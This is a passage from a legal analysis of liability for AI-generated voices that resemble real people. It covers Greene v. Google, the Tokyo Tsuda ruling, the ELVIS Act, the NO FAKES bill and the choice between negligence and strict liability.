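Google first argued that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings, so federal copyright law would displace his claims under California law. Judge Charles Breyer rejected this in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He held that the claims were about the program's output, not its input, and that any copying was only a means of taking the voice. Copyright can protect a recorded performance, but a recording never fixes a voice in its entirety. Breyer contrasted Greene's case with an earlier one in which a singer complained only that someone had reused a sample of her song. Google also argued that Midler didn't apply because a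 human had done the mimicry in that case. Breyer replied that Midler was about imitating voices in general.

The order helps Greene because it treats his claims as not depending on proof that Google trained on his recordings. The forensic voice scores in his complaint, which are meant to prove training, may therefore matter less than Google's casting records. But Breyer was deciding only which court should hear the case. He did not say that an accidental resemblance would be unlawful, and the precedent he relied on involved an explicit instruction to imitate.

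Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, which argues that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if all his allegations were true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge overruled it in October 2026. Because a judge ruling on a demurrer assumes the allegations are true, and Greene alleges that Google imitated him on purpose, his claims could survive this stage without a ruling on whether intent is necessary. The court would have to decide that question if the evidence showed that Google had hired its actor for a relaxed podcasting manner and had never thought of Greene. His claim under section 3344 would then have to overcome both the statute's word "knowingly" and the Midler court's narrow reading of "voice". His judge-made claim would depend on whether California law requires deliberate imitation or the two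 leading cases merely happened to involve it.

Greene also wants Google to delete any data it acquired from him, but that would not affect the likeness if the likeness came from the actor. He is seeking statutory damages for every podcast users have generated. Section 3344 sets a minimum of $750, so a million podcasts would come to $750 million. In 2008, a California appeals court allowed a man whose name a company had put on 14,060 certificates a single $750, rather than $750 for each certificate.

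### The Tokyo ruling on Kenjiro Tsuda's voice

On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court became the first court in Japan to recognise a right to one's voice. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor known for his baritone, had gone to court over a TikTok account that used a synthetic voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The account had over 200,000 subscribers, and viewers often said the narrator sounded like Tsuda. The defence argued that the voice sounded like his but was not his, and that the videos had not harmed his reputation.

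According to Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, Judge Aya Takahashi called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". In Takahashi's view, using Tsuda's voice without permission and with obvious intent to exploit its commercial appeal infringed publicity rights.

The Tokyo court was concerned with the intention to profit from a performer's appeal, whereas OpenAI's rule forbids an attempt to mimic. The emphasis on appeal goes back to a 2012 decision in which Japan's Supreme Court limited publicity rights to uses aimed solely at exploiting a celebrity's power to attract customers. Under the Japanese test, a company could therefore choose a voice innocently and form the forbidden intention later, when it noticed the resemblance and began to advertise with it. In a Japanese version of the Sky dispute, Altman's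 one-word post would probably get more attention than the casting. Tsuda's case left less room for an innocent explanation because the account was called "Nanami", after one of his best-known characters.

The court dismissed Tsuda's demand to delete the videos because the account had already closed. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), the court did not decide whether anyone had infringed Tsuda's own rights, although the remarks Yamaguchi reports refer specifically to his voice. On the newsletter's reading, the court stated a general rule without having to apply it, so it's uncertain how obvious an intention would have to be.

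### Laws written for digital imitations

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the voice is real or simulated. This avoids the gap that the court in Midler found in California's statute. But someone who uses or shares the voice is liable only if they knowingly use it commercially, or make it available to the public knowing that the person hasn't authorised this. The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A general speech product with one accidental soundalike would be hard to describe that way.

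The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. The version introduced in Congress in April 2025 covers highly realistic computer-generated replicas that people can readily identify as a particular person. To be liable, a defendant must have known that the material was an unauthorised replica or wilfully avoided finding out. A developer using a selection process therefore could not rely on its ignorance if it had refused to run a similarity check for fear of the result.

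Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or other personal characteristics without their consent. The prohibition depends on consent, so a performer wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the likeness. A developer could still argue that the likeness isn't an "imitation", since a hired actor speaking naturally may not be imitating anybody.

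### Holding developers to an objective standard

In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that rules about intent are a poor fit for software because current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. If liability depends on intent, a company could escape it by giving a program the work that an employee used to do. They say the law should instead focus on the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program, and that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

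The law can judge conduct without knowing what someone intended. A court can presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. It can also ask whether they took reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable, which means liable for the harm however careful they were. Ayres and Balkin apply these ideas mainly to defamation and copyright, but the ideas would also suit preference training, where thousands of raters can push a model towards the likeness of a performer whom none of them had in mind.

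Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when a developer takes reasonable care but still misses a likeness. Suppose a new voice has a 3% chance of closely resembling a famous person, who would lose $500,000 as a result, so the expected harm is $15,000. A similarity check that catches 60% of these cases would prevent $9,000 of that expected harm. Under an American negligence test from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The developer should therefore run the check if it costs $4,000, but needn't if it costs $12,000. If it runs the check and still misses a likeness, it owes nothing under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it pays, at an average cost of $6,000 for each voice it releases.

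The main objection to strict liability is that natural soundalikes would lose work, as they would under a ban on the outcome. Suppose a company estimates a 30% chance that hiring an actress would lead to a successful $500,000 claim over her natural voice. Hiring her would then add $150,000 to the company's expected costs, probably far more than her fee.

Courts have tried to protect people who naturally resemble a celebrity while stopping advertisers from exploiting them. In Onassis v. Christian Dior (1984), a New York judge barred an advertisement featuring Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The judge accepted that Reynolds could use her own face, but not to deceive the public. A year later, a federal court stopped a video rental company from using a Woody Allen lookalike in advertisements that were likely to confuse people, but let the lookalike keep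 working where a clear disclaimer prevented confusion. Confusion is an objective standard because a court can assess it without proof of intent. It also lets a natural soundalike keep working. It would not satisfy a performer who objects to the resemblance even when everyone knows the voice is someone else's.

Generic styles raise a similar difficulty. Musicians have sued the music generator Suno, alleging that users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke the artist. According to The Tokyo Ticker, Suno replies that the prompt is the user's act, that its system replaces artists' names with genre descriptions, and that the law doesn't protect style. In November 2026 the musicians extended their complaint to a newer model, claiming that it imitates them too, although Suno says it trained that model only on licensed music. The judge then denied Suno's motion to dismiss because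 the complaint had changed, without ruling on these defences.

If developers were strictly liable for any style that listeners associate with a performer, the most famous person in a genre could control much of that genre. The available measures of style would make this worse, since one placed Delacroix's paintings closer to Goya's than to each other. A duty of reasonable care would burden other artists and actors less, but a court would have to decide which checks a careful developer runs, and software that only partly agrees with human listeners isn't an obvious standard.

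### What changes after a complaint

A likeness that began innocently becomes a knowing one if the developer keeps the voice after somebody points it out. Each later decision to keep it is a new choice, and Feeney's phrase "selected or reaffirmed" allows for a purpose that forms only at that point. Warnings can also raise the damages. The punitive award to Waits rested partly on evidence that, before the broadcast, the agency knew of the legal risk and of his refusal to do commercials.

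In the Sky case, OpenAI already knew that a reporter had heard a resemblance, and it learned from the letters from Johansson's lawyers that she objected. Google knew of Greene's objection by March 2026 at the latest, when it moved the lawsuit to federal court, though it can still deny that the host sounds like Greene.

Defamation law offers a parallel. American public figures who sue must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult when a chatbot generated the statement and nobody at the company read it. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI systems kept producing false claims about him after he complained. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss his case. Starbuck still has to prove his allegations, but a complaint that reached the company lets him argue about what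 people there knew.

However, a complaint can't change how a voice came about. If a company hired an actress without thinking of the target, the voice is still the actress's after the target complains, so on the Midler court's reading it would remain outside section 3344. Continuing to use the voice also doesn't prove that the company wanted the resemblance. It may keep the voice despite the likeness because users like it and a replacement would be expensive. Continued use after a complaint is therefore knowing, but not necessarily deliberate in the sense of OpenAI's rule.

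Letting a complaint settle the matter would also be dangerous. In the earlier example of 100 famous broadcasters, a new voice resembled two or three of them on average by chance alone. If a letter were enough to make further use unlawful, any of them could force the company to withdraw the voice. Greene, Laporte and a host of Armchair Expert could all have complained about NotebookLM's host, but they couldn't all be the person Google supposedly set out to imitate. A company accused of a likeness may need a listening test and its own casting records before it knows whether the complaint is justified, whereas a company accused of publishing a falsehood can check the statement against the facts.
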